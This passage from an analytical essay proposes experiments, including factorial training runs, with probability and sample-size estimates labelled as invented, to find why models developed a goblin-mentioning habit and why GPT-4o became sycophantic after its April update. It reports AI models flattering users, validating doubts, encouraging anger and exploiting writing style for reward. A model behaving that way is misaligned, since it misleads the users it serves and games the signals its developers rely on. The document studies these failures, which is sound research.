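OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5, which was released afterward, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI had never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

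GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't say whether the faulty signal was active for all of that training, or how much of the data it filtered in time, so we can't use GPT-5.5 to learn what happens when a developer trains a model without the signal. It does show that retiring a feature from the product won't remove a habit that training has already put into the weights or the data.

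OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone could use it to measure how well the prompt patch works, but the patch doesn't change the faulty weights.

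A proper test needs a model trained entirely after the fix. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate of creature words for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, though counting words is one of the easiest evaluations to run. Astra's system card has headings for hallucinations, deception and obedience to restrictions, but its chapters on model safety and alignment have none for verbal habits.

If a later model did not mention goblins, that would not be enough to show that the reward signal had caused the earlier mentions. OpenAI both removed that signal and filtered out creature words, and the filtering would reduce mentions of goblins whatever their cause. To separate the effects, the company would need four versions of the same training run, one with neither change, one with both, and one with each change alone.

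| | Creature words left in the data | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | The original training | Tests the filter alone |
| **Nerdy reward removed** | Tests removal alone | OpenAI's fix |

The bottom-left version would remove the reward but keep the contaminated data. If its goblins disappeared, that would show the reward had been necessary. If they persisted there but disappeared in the bottom-right version, which would also remove the contaminated data, that would show the data had been enough to sustain them.

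It would also help to check whether another stylistic habit replaced the goblins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of writing style the most common form of reward hacking. Its main example is length. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so a model can learn to write more without becoming more accurate or helpful. One early guess in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* was that models that try too hard to write well, without really understanding good writing, become fixated on one or two tricks. If that is right, filtering out creature words might just lead to another trick, and a developer who counted only goblins would think the problem was fixed.

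### How much a cure would prove

Success in a clean removal test would support the misspecification reading, but less strongly than one might expect, because a bad reward could also have set off a change of mechanism. For instance, an approval signal might make a model much better at working out what each user believes, and this new skill might then displace an older habit of checking whether the belief is true. Retraining without the signal would prevent both changes, so the flattery would go away, just as it would if the signal had rewarded compliments directly.

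Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. If misspecification fully explains a regression, let the chance that removal cures it be 0.9. On the strong form, let there be an even chance that the blamed reward set off the change. Removal then cures it with probability 0.9 if the reward did so and 0.1 if something else did, which averages 0.5. The likelihood ratio for a cure is

$$\frac{P(\text{cure} \mid \text{misspecification})}{P(\text{cure} \mid \text{strong form})} = \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8.$$

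For someone who began with equal confidence in the two explanations, a cure would raise confidence in misspecification from 50% to 64%, a modest shift for an expensive experiment. A failed removal would be more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 to 0.5, and would lower that confidence from 50% to 17%. If the strong form always involved the blamed reward, a cure would be equally likely under both explanations and would not help us choose between them.

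A researcher could learn more by training the same starting model in separate runs, with approval given none, half or all of its original weight, and measuring flattery and capability after each. If flattery rose with the weight of approval while scores in mathematics and coding stayed flat, a gain in capability couldn't explain the flattery. A sudden jump in flattery between two weights wouldn't count against misspecification, since a small change in the weight of an ordinary reward can change behavior abruptly.

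How long flattery persists under further training can also be evidence, but only when compared with another habit, since we have seen that a habit survives when no remaining reward opposes it. A researcher could plant a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, in the same model until it was about as frequent as the flattery, then train the model further with equal penalties for both. If the flattery took far longer to fade, ordinary inertia would be a poor explanation, and it would be worth looking for a deeper change.

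Behaviours that were never rewarded may be the most revealing. After the April update, GPT-4o encouraged anger and validated doubts as well as giving compliments. A researcher could check the training records for bad behaviours that had received no extra reward, then train the model to stop flattering people and see whether those behaviours faded too. If they did, they probably shared a cause with the flattery. The repair of models with emergent misalignment suggests this can happen. If they remained after the flattery stopped, the update had an effect that its reward scores don't explain. That would be bad generalization, but the strong form also requires a link to a gain in capability.

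### Redundant signals and contaminated data

The calculation above gave failed removals somewhat too much weight, because it assumed that the researcher had found the only signal responsible. Two signals may reward the same behavior. Suppose a frank answer leads a flattering one by 0.15 on the primary reward, while thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences each favor the flattering answer by 0.20. (These numbers are invented too.) With both signals in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. If the researcher removes only one of them, it still leads by 0.05, so testing each signal separately would make it seem that neither was responsible.

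GPT-4o may well have been in this position, since OpenAI had reportedly trained it on side-by-side preferences before April. If redundancy cut the chance that removing the blamed reward would fix the behavior from 0.9 to 0.6 wherever a reward was responsible, the probability of a failed removal would be 0.4 under misspecification and 0.65 under the strong form. A failure would then lower confidence in misspecification only from 50% to 38%. Removing all the approval-based signals together, then restoring them one at a time, would solve this problem.

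Interactions between changes can mislead in the other direction. In the earlier example, removing any one of the three changes made the frank answer rank first again.

Contaminated data can make a correct diagnosis look wrong for years. If each new model inherits a fraction $b$ of the previous model's excess goblins through reused outputs, the excess after $n$ generations without the reward is

$$x_n = b^n x_0.$$

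With $b = 0.5$, the habit takes four generations to fall below a tenth of its original level. If $b$ is greater than 1, the habit keeps growing even though nobody rewards it any longer. The increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 might be this kind of growth, but it might equally have occurred because the faulty signal was still present during GPT-5.5's training.

Outsiders can study contamination on small models without access to OpenAI's rewards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supplies nearly everything they would need. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 user messages from a public dataset. The prompt they gave it closely followed the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and required a goblin in every answer. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, the model warned the user about "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers kept only the answers that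 complied with the prompt.

Someone could mix these answers into ordinary training data at 0%, 1%, 5% and 25%, then count how often the model mentions goblins under a plain prompt. They could estimate $b$ by training a second model on the first one's outputs. They would learn how much of the habit can spread through reused data, but nothing about the reward that first produced it.

### The decisive experiment

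For GPT-4o, the best test would vary the approval signals and the technical training separately. OpenAI combined the two in the April update, so comparing the released versions can't separate their effects. The experiment would start with the model from just before the update and make four versions: one with neither component, one with the approval signals alone, one with the technical training alone, and one with both. The table gives invented rates of flattery for three possible outcomes.

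| Training | Approval is the cause | Capability is the cause | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Approval signals only | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Technical training only | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Both | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The third row matters most. If technical training made the model flatter people when no approval signal rewarded it, misspecified approval signals couldn't be the whole explanation. The researchers would still have to check that the technical rewards didn't accidentally favour flattery. The result would meet the strong form only if the model's capability scores also rose and the developer's existing tests missed the change. Those tests would have to cover honesty towards users, which rules out OpenAI's tests from April 2025.

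In the last column, the effect of both components together exceeds the sum of their separate effects by

$$25 - 8 - 8 + 5 = 14$$

percentage points. That might happen if a more capable model were better at earning approval. The reward would still be at fault, but gains in capability would make the fault steadily more serious.

Retrained copies of a model can differ by chance, so one run of each kind wouldn't be enough. If the rate of flattery had a standard deviation of four points between runs, five runs of each kind would give the 14-point effect a standard error of about 3.6 points, small enough to make the effect clear. That would take 20 post-training runs, which is a lot of computing for a model OpenAI has withdrawn, but far less than repeating pre-training 20 times.

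The primary reward should have the same weight in every run, and the runs without technical training should get an equal amount of neutral training in its place. None of the fine-tuning data should come from a model that was already sycophantic. The researchers should choose their sycophancy tests in advance, keep them out of the reward, and include long conversations and unfamiliar topics. They should also measure the anger and delusions that users reported, so that they don't consider the problem solved when only the compliments have stopped.

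Only OpenAI could run this experiment on GPT-4o. Other researchers could use the same design on an open model, with simulated users supplying the approval. They couldn't establish what happened in April 2025, but they could find out whether technical training without a reward for approval ever makes a model more sycophantic.
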